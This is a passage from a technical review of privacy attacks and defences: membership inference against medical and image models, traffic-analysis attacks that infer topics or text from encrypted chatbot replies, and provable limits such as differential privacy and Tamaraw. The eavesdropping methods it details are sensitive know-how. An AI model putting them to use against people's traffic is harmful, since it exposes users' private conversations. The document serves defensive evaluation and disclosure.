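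Individual risk also varies widely in medical data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that aggregate measures can severely underestimate the risk to individual patients. They attacked models trained on seven kinds of medical dataset, one of which contained 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The number of patients at high risk rose substantially as models grew larger. Attacks were also more successful against under-represented groups, which the researchers defined by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan. An average can therefore hide weaker protection for some groups. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), where some of the researchers work, reports that they want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing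 a model.

Ordinary good training may greatly reduce the average risk. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting. The share of members that LiRA identified, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they started from a model already trained on public images, it fell to 0.5%, while the model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. But these are averages over the whole dataset, so a few records could still be highly exposed. The records LiRA flagged with most confidence also changed considerably from one run to the next, so a single run is a poor way to find out who is most at risk.

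A developer who finds the most exposed records might want to delete them, but earlier research found that this can make other records more exposed, an outcome called the "privacy onion" effect. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) looked for the effect with a defence that filters out such records. The researchers used DP-SGD to train 1,000 models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added a blank image as a canary to the training data of half the models. After filtering, no ordinary image was nearly as exposed as the canary had been before. The effect depends on the training method, so this result may not apply to other defences.

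### Comparing defences fairly

The same problems can arise when researchers compare defences for web traffic or voices. A fair comparison changes only the defence. Testers can first set a minimum accuracy, or a maximum bandwidth and delay, then tune each defence for the most privacy within that limit. The limit needs to be tight, since DP-SGD's leak rose from 9.5% to 63.2% for a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. If a defence can't meet the limit, testers can plot privacy against accuracy, bandwidth or delay at several settings.

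Testers should use the same data and, where possible, the same model design for every defence. They shouldn't copy a competing defence's score from its original paper, because that score may come from easier data or a weaker attack.

Each defence should also get the same amount of tuning. Designers tend to spend longer on their own method, and a competing defence left on its default settings will look worse than it is. The comparison should include the best version of DP-SGD and an undefended model trained with ordinary measures against overfitting. Adversarial regularisation, for instance, was no better than stopping an undefended model's training early.

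To treat defences equally, testers should put similar effort into adapting the attack and the canaries to each one, then compare the highest leak they find for each. The attacks can differ, since label-only attacks suit HAMP and attacks on the encoder suit self-supervised learning. Testers should also give every attacker the same access, which wasn't done when self-supervised learning was compared with the other defences.

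Testers should report the risk to the most exposed people as well as the average risk. For web traffic, this could be the attacker's recall on the most recognisable site, and for voices, the error rate for the most recognisable speaker. They should choose the site or speaker using one part of the data and measure the risk on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. In the MNIST experiment, the apparent leak from the most exposed ordinary image fell to zero when the researchers corrected for having picked it from so many images.

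## How well have defences for encrypted chatbot traffic been tested?

Chatbot providers began to defend their traffic only in 2024, so researchers have had much less time to attack these defences than those for Tor or voices. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but barely changes its length:

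$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + \text{a constant}.$$

An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record the size and timing of every piece of the reply.

### The token-length attack

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that the sizes alone can reveal the text. If a reply begins "I need more details", an undefended service reveals the token lengths 1, 5, 5 and 8, because a token usually includes the space before the word. A huge number of sentences fit any such list, so the researchers trained a language model to turn the lists into likely sentences, and gave it each guess as context for the next. They accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

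The researchers also adapted the attack to services that grouped tokens. OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' programs use, sent tokens in pairs, so they trained another model on paired lengths. Pairing made the attack harder but didn't stop it. The new model recovered the gist of a reply's opening 17.7% of the time, compared with 38.2% for ChatGPT in a browser when tokens arrived one at a time.

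Weiss and colleagues recommended adding random padding, sending larger groups of tokens, or sending the whole reply at once. They contacted the vendors in February 2024, and most patched their systems within a month. Anthropic, Perplexity and two others didn't respond to six weeks of messages. The researchers confirmed for vendors whether the fixes worked, but they give no figures in their account of the disclosure.

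### Whisper Leak

Grouping and padding may hide individual words without hiding what a conversation is about. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested this on 28 models in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They asked 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and mixed the replies with replies to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the attacker had to recognise wordings it had not seen in training.

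The researchers trained three classifiers on packet sizes and timing: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network for sequences; and a version of BERT, a small language model, adapted to read sizes and gaps as if they were words. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 46% here, the share of target conversations in the data. The best classifier for each chatbot model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest of these best scores was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

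Real users rarely ask about money laundering, so the researchers also projected the attacker's precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they reported 100% precision at 20% recall. This projection rests on little data. Their figures fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in a set of that size corresponds to about 4.27 in 10,000, so precision at 50% recall would be

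$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 4.27} \approx 10.5\%,$$

which is exactly the figure they give for four of the models. A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,340 conversations. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as one in 800, and precision at 20% recall would then be below 2%. The researchers themselves advise a conservative reading of these projections.

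The test may also have been easy because few random Quora questions are about financial crime, so the results don't show whether the classifier could tell money laundering from, say, tax fraud.

### Padding, batching and injection

McDonald and Bar Or then tested three defences. *Random padding* adds text of random length to each message. *Token batching* holds tokens back and sends several together. *Packet injection* sends fake messages of realistic sizes at random moments between the real ones. These are the results for gpt-4o-mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it least:

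| Defence | Traffic | Classifier | AUPRC without defence | AUPRC with defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Real, from Microsoft's Azure service | LightGBM | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Batches of 5 tokens | Simulated | LSTM or LightGBM | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Packet injection | Simulated | Not named | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

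To test padding, the researchers collected new traffic with the defence on and off and ran five trials, so they presumably trained LightGBM on padded traffic. They don't say whether they retrained the classifiers for the simulated defences. The high score against batching suggests they did, since a classifier trained on single tokens would probably fail on groups of five. The chart of the batching results names the LSTM in its title but LightGBM in its caption.

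LightGBM was probably not the strongest of the three classifiers against padding. In the main test of gpt-4o-mini on Azure, without padding, it scored 91.3% and BERT scored 93.4%. BERT also improved most with extra training data in a larger experiment on a related model. LightGBM's score against padding is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the researchers' other classifiers might have scored higher. Padding also had a small effect compared with the variation between data collections, since LightGBM scored higher on the padded traffic than it had on unpadded traffic in the main test.

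Random padding leaves information behind because random amounts average out. Suppose every message gets between 0 and $D$ extra bytes, with all amounts equally likely. The attacker can subtract the average, $D/2$. After $n$ messages, the typical error in her estimate of the reply's average token length is about

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{12\,n}}.$$

With up to 48 bytes of padding and 400 messages, the error is only 0.7 bytes. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that cumulative sizes like these, together with timing, explain the remaining leak.

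Padding doesn't hide timing. In a 2024 attack, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used only the speed of replies to distinguish between specific messages on ChatGPT and Claude, or to infer the user's language. Their paper's abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*.

Batching looks more effective in simulation than in real services. In the simulation, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the best classifiers scored 99% on their traffic. They still scored 83.5% on traffic from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens per message. These classifiers were trained on the services' real traffic, so the results are for a retrained attacker.

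Injection cut the score of a classifier that used only sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini but left it almost unchanged on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 90.0% before injection is low, since the LSTM had scored 99.9% on Grok 3 mini using only sizes. The simulation first merged packets that arrived almost together, which may have discarded useful information. A stronger classifier might also have done better.

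### A test of padding sizes

*Speculative decoding* creates another pattern in packet sizes. To save time, the service guesses several tokens ahead and has the main model check them. Correct guesses go out together, so predictable passages arrive in larger packets. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Its classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

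Up to 48 bytes of random padding cut the attack's accuracy from 100% to 27% on REST, one of the systems tested, and to nearly the 2% expected by chance on two others. Combining the tokens from 20 rounds of guessing left accuracy on REST at 52%. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to 2%. It is unclear from the description of these tests whether the classifier was trained on defended traffic, so the results for random padding and combining tokens may overstate the protection. Padding to a constant size doesn't depend on the classifier in the same way, but it leaves the number and timing of messages visible.

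### What providers deployed

According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other providers declined to act, and some never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages.

Microsoft describes the fixes on its security blog. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" that contains random text of variable length, and Azure copied it. Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft says it verified that Azure's padding reduces the attack to a level it considers "no longer a practical risk". The published evidence for this is the drop from 97.5% to 92.9%, which Microsoft's own employees measured. They don't report the attack's precision on padded traffic for a rare topic, which would be a better test of the claim.

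### NetEcho

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, studied services that already batched or padded their traffic. They extracted two kinds of information from it: how many tokens arrived together, and how many characters those tokens contained. They then trained an LSTM on each service's traffic to recognise ten medical or ten legal topics, so guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Service | What the eavesdropper sees | Token counts only: medical / legal | With lengths: medical / legal |
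|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API | Groups of 1 to 3 tokens | 72.6% / 53.8% | 93.7% / 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | Mostly pairs of tokens | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Single tokens | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on a padded model | Single tokens, unpadded | 77.7% / 64.9% | 91.6% / 89.6% |

The last two rows show a weakness in deployment. Many companies build chatbots on another company's model. The model's provider may batch or pad the text it sends to these companies, but their software then sends users single, unpadded tokens, so an eavesdropper near the user sees traffic that neither defence protects. The 91.6% for the attack on the padded model therefore doesn't measure how well padding works.

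Zhang and colleagues separately simulated padding and report that it left the attack no more effective than one using token counts alone. For the GPT-4o services, that would be close to guessing. McDonald and Bar Or measured 92.9% on padded traffic from gpt-4o-mini, which suggests a less complete defence. Their task was easier because they had only one topic to detect, but they also gave the classifier the raw sizes and times, which still contain information after random padding.

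In another simulation, the researchers inserted dummy packets, copied from real ones, at random places. On the DeepSeek API, accuracy on legal topics stayed near 94% with 20% extra packets but fell to 24% with 50%. The drop could mean that the dummies hid the topic or that the classifier failed to learn. Some results suggest poor training. For example, accuracy on medical conversations with the padded model rose from 69% to 94% when the share of dummies rose from 1% to 5%. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the classifier for each setting.

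*NetEcho* also reconstructs whole conversations. It finds similar conversations in the attacker's own collection, then has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths. *NetEcho* reports an average success rate of 95%, but counts a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. In the medical test, prompts from the attacker's collection had a similarity in meaning of 0.943 before any reconstruction, and the full attack scored between 0.937 and 0.962. A measure based on matching characters is more informative. On legal replies, that score rose from 0.416 to 0.857 for the GPT-4o chatbot but only to 0.493 for the API, where sending tokens in pairs protected much of the exact wording.

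Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack on the best-defended services, the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These combined batching with padding, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes, which Zhang and colleagues classed as full protection. They also describe OpenAI's API as batched but unpadded, so they probably collected their traffic before OpenAI's fix of August 2025.

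### The 2026 benchmark

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) provide much more data for such tests in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 conversations by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. A random forest then identified the type of prompt, such as coding or summarising, from the reply traffic alone. Its accuracy was 67.4% on prompts that weren't in its training data, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results.

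Although the title refers to cloud services, the researchers ran the models on their own server, which sent each piece of text as a separate message. They did not test padding or batching. The two countermeasures they tested were meant to hide which model was replying. Rewording the prompts cut the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness of the model's answers cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The researchers describe these as effects on fingerprints learned under a fixed configuration, which suggests that the attacker did not adapt to the countermeasures. An attacker who also trained on reworded prompts might recover much of the lost accuracy.

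A separate experiment gives some idea of what perfect padding would leave exposed. Researchers recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task and trained a classifier to identify the task. It was right 85.3% or 86.0% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. When retrained without any features based on size, it was still right 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

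Padding individual tokens may also do little to protect users of a single agent, because web searches, image downloads and waits for other software produce much larger traffic patterns than the length of a word does. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents someone was using.

### Attacks and defences still to try

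None of these studies tested chatbot defences with the strongest website fingerprinting classifiers, such as Robust Fingerprinting or Laserbeak, which were designed for traffic with added dummy packets and delays. The studies also don't report applying a random defence to the same recordings several times to make more training data, a method used in the 2023 re-test of website fingerprinting defences. An attacker could easily do this with random padding, because she can work out the sizes before padding from the text of her own conversations.

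Constant-size padding also deserves a test on commercial services, because it may add less data than it seems to. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* reports a 230-fold increase in data, but counts only the text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API sends about 264 bytes of other data with each token. If those bytes are counted, padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make a one-token message about five times as large. Batching would reduce the overhead further, since several tokens could share one padded message.

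Delays need the same care. *Mirage* (2026) defends against a related attack, in which another customer measures how soon a reply starts to learn whether the service has recently processed the same text. It delays the first piece of the reply by $\Delta$ and every later piece by the same amount. If piece $i$ was ready at time $a_i$, it goes out at $e_i = a_i + \Delta$, and

$$e_{i+1} - e_i = a_{i+1} - a_i.$$

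The gaps between pieces stay the same, and so do their sizes, so the delay gives almost no protection against someone recording the connection.

No outside group seems to have published a test of the padding that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced in 2025. Such a test need not be expensive, since anyone with an account can record padded replies to their own questions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues spent about $40 on their initial collection of conversations from DeepSeek and OpenAI.

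## Can a test say anything about attackers not yet invented?

Testing a defence against more attacks can't prove that no attack will ever beat it. The results cover only the attacks people have tried so far, while whether any attack can work depends on the defended data themselves. WTF-PAD, for example, did well against the four attacks in its designers' test but badly against Deep Fingerprinting, which came later.

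Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by estimating from recorded data how well the best possible classifier could do, or by designing defences that can be proved to limit every attacker.

### Estimating the lowest possible error

Suppose page A usually takes about 4 seconds to load and page B about 6, but both sometimes take 5. An attacker who sees only the loading time will make some mistakes even if she knows exactly how often each page takes each time. Her error rate is then the *Bayes error*, the lowest error any classifier could reach on this kind of observation. For a secret $s$ and an observation $O$, it is

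$$R^* = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_s P(s \mid O)\Big].$$

Nobody knows these probabilities for real web traffic. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, avoids needing them by using a simple classifier called nearest neighbour, which gives a new trace the label of the most similar trace in the training data. With unlimited data, that trace is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second random draw from the same probabilities. If traces of this kind come from page A 82% of the time, the best classifier always answers A and is wrong 18% of the time. Nearest neighbour is wrong whenever the two draws differ, about $2 \times 0.82 \times 0.18 \approx 30\%$ of the time.

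Cherubin works backwards from the nearest-neighbour error, using a result that Cover and Hart proved in 1967. With $L$ equally likely classes and a nearest-neighbour error of $R$,

$$R^* \;\ge\; \frac{L-1}{L}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{L}{L-1}R}\right).$$

For $L = 2$ and $R = 0.30$, the right-hand side is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sqrt{0.4}) \approx 0.18$, so no attacker could be more than about 82% accurate.

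Cherubin applied the formula to 100 web pages with 90 visits each, using the features of five published attacks. The lowest possible error came out at 6.2% without a defence, 48.6% with WTF-PAD and 69.0% with Tamaraw.

These figures have two limitations. First, the formula holds only in the limit of infinite data, and no general proof shows how quickly an estimate approaches the true value. With few recordings, the nearest neighbour may not be close, so the classifier makes extra mistakes and the defence looks safer than it is. Second, the formula covers only attackers who use the chosen features. Cherubin tried to avoid choosing features by comparing whole traces, but this gave higher error estimates. In theory they should have been the lowest, since whole traces contain everything the features do, but whole traces vary so much that 90 visits per page provide few close neighbours.

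An estimate of the lowest error any attack can achieve is wrong if a real attack achieves a lower one. An older method, which counts how many pages produce exactly the same traffic, put the lowest possible error against Tamaraw at 91%, but Cherubin points out that an existing attack already had an error of 86.6%.

The same thing later happened to Cherubin's own method. Veicht and colleagues used it to estimate the minimum error on 100 sites with 90 visits each. The error of the Tik-Tok attack, which learns its own features, was below the estimated minimum for every defence they tested except those that send packets at a constant rate. For one setting of FRONT, the estimated minimum was 67%, but Tik-Tok's error was 16% with 4,500 visits per site.

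### Measuring leakage in bits

Accuracy gives an attacker no credit for near misses. If she narrows 100 sites down to two and then guesses wrong, she scores nothing for that visit, though she has learned a lot. *Mutual information* counts this partial knowledge. It is the drop in uncertainty about the site $S$ when the attacker sees the traffic $O$,

$$I(S;O) = H(S) - H(S \mid O),$$

measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely sites, and identifying one site among 100 takes about 6.64 bits.

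Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, show that a classifier's accuracy is only loosely linked to how much information the traffic leaks. If a classifier identifies 5% of visits to 100 sites, the traffic could leak anywhere from 0.06 to 6.36 bits. Veicht and colleagues later explained that the leak can reach the top of that range only if the classifier is poor. If 5% were the best that any classifier could do, the traffic could reveal at most about 2.3 bits.

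Li and colleagues built WeFDE to estimate the leak. It starts with 3,043 hand-designed features, discards duplicates and groups those that are strongly related. It then estimates how likely each site is to produce each combination of values. Across more than 200,000 page visits, the most revealing single feature, the rounded number of outgoing packets, leaked 3.45 bits. They also found that WTF-PAD's leak was "unusually high", and Deep Fingerprinting's 90% accuracy supported this finding.

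A later test makes that success less impressive. When Veicht and colleagues ran a version of WeFDE on other recordings, its combined estimate was close to the maximum with or without a defence. This was true even for CS-BuFLO, which sends packets at a nearly constant rate and kept every attack they tried below 20% accuracy. Testers can't use a tool to identify weak defences if it reports a large leak for all of them.

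### Letting a network choose the features

DeepSE-WF, the tool that Veicht and colleagues designed, combines the nearest-neighbour formula with learned features:

1. Apply the defence to the recordings and split them into two parts.
2. Train an attack network, such as Deep Fingerprinting, on one part.
3. Remove the network's last layers, so that it turns each trace into a vector instead of naming a site.
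4. Measure the nearest-neighbour error on the vectors of the other part, and put it into the formula.
5. Repeat with different inputs, and keep the lowest result.

It can also estimate mutual information from the same vectors. These are the lowest error estimates from four network designs, for 100 sites, next to the error of the best of six real attacks:

| Defence | Estimate, 100 visits per site | Estimate, 4,500 visits per site | Best attack, 4,500 visits per site |
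|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| WTF-PAD | 24.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| FRONT (one of two settings) | 46.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| CS-BuFLO | 68.7% | 67.2% | 80.9% |
| Tamaraw | 83.9% | 85.4% | 93.2% |

With 100 visits per site, a tester would have concluded that FRONT forces every attacker to be wrong almost half the time, but with 4,500 visits the estimated minimum error rate drops to 4.2%. The estimates for CS-BuFLO and Tamaraw hardly changed, which is some evidence that more recordings won't help an attacker much against those defences. A tester should therefore compute the estimate at several sample sizes and distrust it if it is still falling as the sample grows.

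Veicht and colleagues also checked DeepSE-WF on an artificial defence whose Bayes error they knew. The defence merges the traffic of $M$ page loads, one of which is the secret. Even an attacker who recognises all $M$ pages has to guess which one is the secret, so the lowest possible error is $1 - 1/M$. DeepSE-WF's estimate was below the error of a real attack, as it should be, but above the true minimum. They attribute the overestimate to limited data, information lost in the learned features and possibly the network's cut-off at 5,000 packets.

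The tool therefore measures what current network designs can do more than it measures the data. A low estimate is strong evidence against a defence because a simple classifier has already found the leak, but a high estimate is as ambiguous as a failed attack.

### A benchmark that combines attacks and estimates

Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, use such estimates alongside ordinary attacks. Their observer knows which website someone is on and tries to work out which page they are reading, such as a particular product on Amazon. The traffic doesn't go through Tor or a VPN, so the observer can see packet sizes. The researchers copied 100 pages from each of five websites and, for every defence, replayed each page 500 times through their own software. They tuned the defence to each website, then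 tuned five attackers to the defended traffic.

They also ran WeFDE and DeepSE-WF and took the larger of the two leak estimates, $\hat I$. From this they calculated

$$K^* = 2^{\,H(Y) - \hat I},$$

where $Y$ is the page. $K^*$ is roughly the number of pages that still seem plausible after the attacker has seen the traffic. It would be 100 if she had learned nothing and 1 if she were certain.

Cebere and colleagues warn that $K^*$ is not a bound, because both tools may miss part of the leak. Their own attack results show that this happened. If an attacker has the right page among her top five a fraction $a$ of the time, her remaining uncertainty can't exceed

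$$h(a) + a\log_2 5 + (1-a)\log_2 95,$$

where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. Raising 2 to this power gives the largest number of plausible pages that her success allows. The last column below applies this to some of their results for versions of FRONT and Tamaraw that run in the user's browser:

| Website and defence | Best attacker's Macro-F1 | Right page in top five | $K^*$ | Most that the top-five score allows |
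|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, FRONT | 0.54 | 87% | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| Wikipedia, FRONT | 0.43 | 70% | 27.7 | 22.3 |
| Amazon, Tamaraw | 0.24 | 51% | 38.4 | 42.3 |
| Udemy, Tamaraw | 0.88 | 99% | 2.5 | 5.4 |

In the first two rows, $K^*$ is higher than the attack results allow, so both tools missed information that a working attack had found. Better attacks might lower the limit further. The benchmark used Robust Fingerprinting's network but not its packet counts in time slots, because those would have discarded the packet sizes. A tester who publishes an estimate like $K^*$ should at least check it against the best attack.

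### A proof that covers every attacker

*Differential privacy* avoids estimation by building the limit into the defence. It requires some randomness in how the data holder produces the output, such as the noise in DP-SGD. Let $M(D)$ be the output for dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be the same dataset without one person's record. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

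for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every such pair of datasets, in either order. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

A membership attacker looks at the output and answers "member" for some outputs and "non-member" for others. If $S$ is the set for which she answers "member", the left-hand side is her true positive rate and the probability on the right is her false positive rate. So

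$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose $S$, so it holds even if she uses a classifier that nobody has invented, has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset.

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, she can identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the same calculation gives 298%, which sets no limit. The inequality restricts her only when her false positive rate is below about 0.03%. Reversing the roles of the two datasets gives a second inequality, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ it guarantees only that she misses at least about 0.03% of members. Only testing can show whether a model with $\varepsilon = 8$ protects people from this attacker better than these limits guarantee.

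The guarantee also weakens when a person has several records in the dataset. Someone with eight records gets only $8\varepsilon$, so a respectable $\varepsilon = 1$ per record becomes 8. In the simplest analysis, the $\varepsilon$ values also add up when a company makes several releases from the same data.

### Auditing the proof

A proof can contain a mistake, and so can the code that is supposed to implement it. In an *audit*, a tester attacks the system to check the claimed $\varepsilon$. Rearranging the inequality gives

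$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a developer claims $\varepsilon = 1$, and an attack identifies 5% of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If $\delta$ is negligible, the true $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, so the claim is false. The developer may, for example, have forgotten to clip some gradients or added too little noise.

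An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because the attack may be weak. The number of trials also limits what an audit can show. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and her attack classifies all 2,000 correctly. The true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so she can conclude only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8, even if the system provides no privacy.

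The proved and audited figures can differ greatly. The DP-SGD model with $\varepsilon \approx 3{,}600$ leaked 2.7% of its canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 3.3. The proof may be far too pessimistic about an attacker who sees only the finished model, or a better attack may exist, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

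### Provable limits for web traffic

Tamaraw sends packets at fixed rates, so an attacker can learn only from the length of a trace. The defence partly hides the length too, by adding dummy packets until the number in each direction is a multiple of, say, 100. The attacker's best strategy is to guess the page that most often has the padded length she sees. If 10 recorded visits share a length, and 4 were to page A, 3 to page B and 3 to page C, she can be right at most 40% of the time.

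This calculation shows why large groups aren't enough. Ten visits with identical traffic offer no protection if all ten were to the same page. In *Lightening the Load* (2025), Khajavi and Wang express the limit as

$$P(\text{attacker is right} \mid f') \;\le\; \frac{\max_w n_w(f')}{n(f')},$$

where $n(f')$ is the number of visits that end up as the defended trace $f'$, and $n_w(f')$ is how many of them were to page $w$.

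Published attack results support the proof. Khajavi and Wang list the best published accuracies as 96.6% against WTF-PAD, 95.9% against FRONT and 25.3% against Tamaraw. Pulls and colleagues have since reached 44.8% against Tamaraw with their own settings. The higher accuracy is possible because the limit depends on the settings and the pages. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes Tamaraw as broken, citing Deep Fingerprinting and the 2023 re-test. But Deep Fingerprinting was only 11.8% accurate against Tamaraw, and the re-test didn't include Tamaraw.

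However, the limit is an average over pages, and a page with an unusual length may have no others it could be mistaken for. Cherubin estimated how well an attacker could tell one page from all the rest. For the most exposed page under Tamaraw, the estimated lowest error was only 2.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tamaraw is also expensive, since one pair of rates has to suit every page. Khajavi and Wang's version, Adaptive Tamaraw, tries to reduce the cost:

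1. Before anyone uses the defence, sort recorded page loads into recurring traffic patterns, since one page can produce several.
2. Group patterns from different pages into *anonymity sets*, and choose cheaper sending rates for each set.
3. Start every real page load at the same cautious rates.
4. Once a classifier recognises which set the traffic resembles, switch to that set's rates.

All traffic that joins a set switches at the same moment, so the time of the switch reveals the set but not the page within it. With large sets, the proved limit on an attacker's accuracy is below 30%. Settings chosen for efficiency cut total overhead by up to 99 percentage points compared with Tamaraw, but they weaken the limit. Unlike older defences based on anonymity sets, this one also works on pages that weren't in the original recordings.

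NetShaper, from 2024, applies differential privacy to network traffic. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) says that NetShaper can calculate the least bandwidth and delay needed for a chosen $\varepsilon$ under given network conditions. Here, too, repetition weakens the protection. If each stretch of traffic had $\varepsilon = 0.1$, eighty stretches about the same secret would add up to $\varepsilon = 8$ in the simplest analysis.

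### How little can a defence leak?

Two theoretical results from 2026 concern defences in general. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* proves that some leakage is unavoidable if a system changes traffic only slightly. Suppose two applications differ by at least $\Delta$ in the average of some traffic measurement. Encryption, padding and transmission together change the traffic by at most $C$ on average, and the observer still sees a fraction $\rho$ of the resulting difference. If $C < \Delta/2L$, where $L$ is the most that the measurement can change per unit of change in the traffic, then

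$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $X$ is the application and $Y$ is what the observer sees. With $\Delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$, $C = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, the leak is at least 0.016 bits. The word "inevitability" is too strong if it suggests that no defence can stop the leak. A defence that changes the traffic by $\Delta/2L$ or more falls outside the theorem.

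Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, calculate the lowest possible leak for a given cost. They measure cost by the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$, the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another. For two equally likely applications with traffic distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, they show that leakage can reach zero only when the cost is at least

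$$D_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, W_1(P_0, P_1),$$

provided a suitable midpoint between the two distributions exists. If one application's packets are always 20 milliseconds apart and another's 60, the cheapest perfect defence puts both at, say, 40, an average change of 20. Below this threshold, each further unit of cost removes no more leakage than the one before.

They then measured how far three defences were from the optimum. FRONT leaked 0.028 bits more than necessary for its overhead, WTF-PAD 0.034 and TrafficSliver 0.124. The calculation treats the secret as if it were drawn afresh for every packet, but a real visitor loads one site, so every packet gives a clue to the same secret and small leaks can add up. If the packets were independent, a leak of 0.03 bits from each could be enough to distinguish two sites almost perfectly after a few hundred packets.

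The measurements also used only the gaps between packets, for the five pairs of sites whose gaps differed most. The optimum is exact only for defences that treat each packet independently of earlier ones. The limit for defences that adapt during transmission is an open problem.

### What the proof leaves out

A guarantee covers only the observations in its mathematical model. Walkie-Talkie's 50% limit applied to the order and direction of packets, and timing got around it in simulation. The reason is visible in an identity that *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* uses to divide up a leak. On Tor, where all cells have the same size, it becomes

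$$I(S;\, \text{direction, timing}) = I(S;\, \text{direction}) + I(S;\, \text{timing} \mid \text{direction}).$$

A proof that the first term on the right is small does not limit the second. In the paper's measurements on 95 sites, which used simple summaries of each trace, FRONT cut the direction term by 63%, but timing still added 0.021 bits.

Repeated visits can cause a similar failure. The limit for Adaptive Tamaraw applies to one page load at a time. Someone who reads ten pages on the same website gives the observer ten padded lengths, which together may make the website easy to recognise even if one length would not. A guarantee against this would have to cover the whole browsing session.

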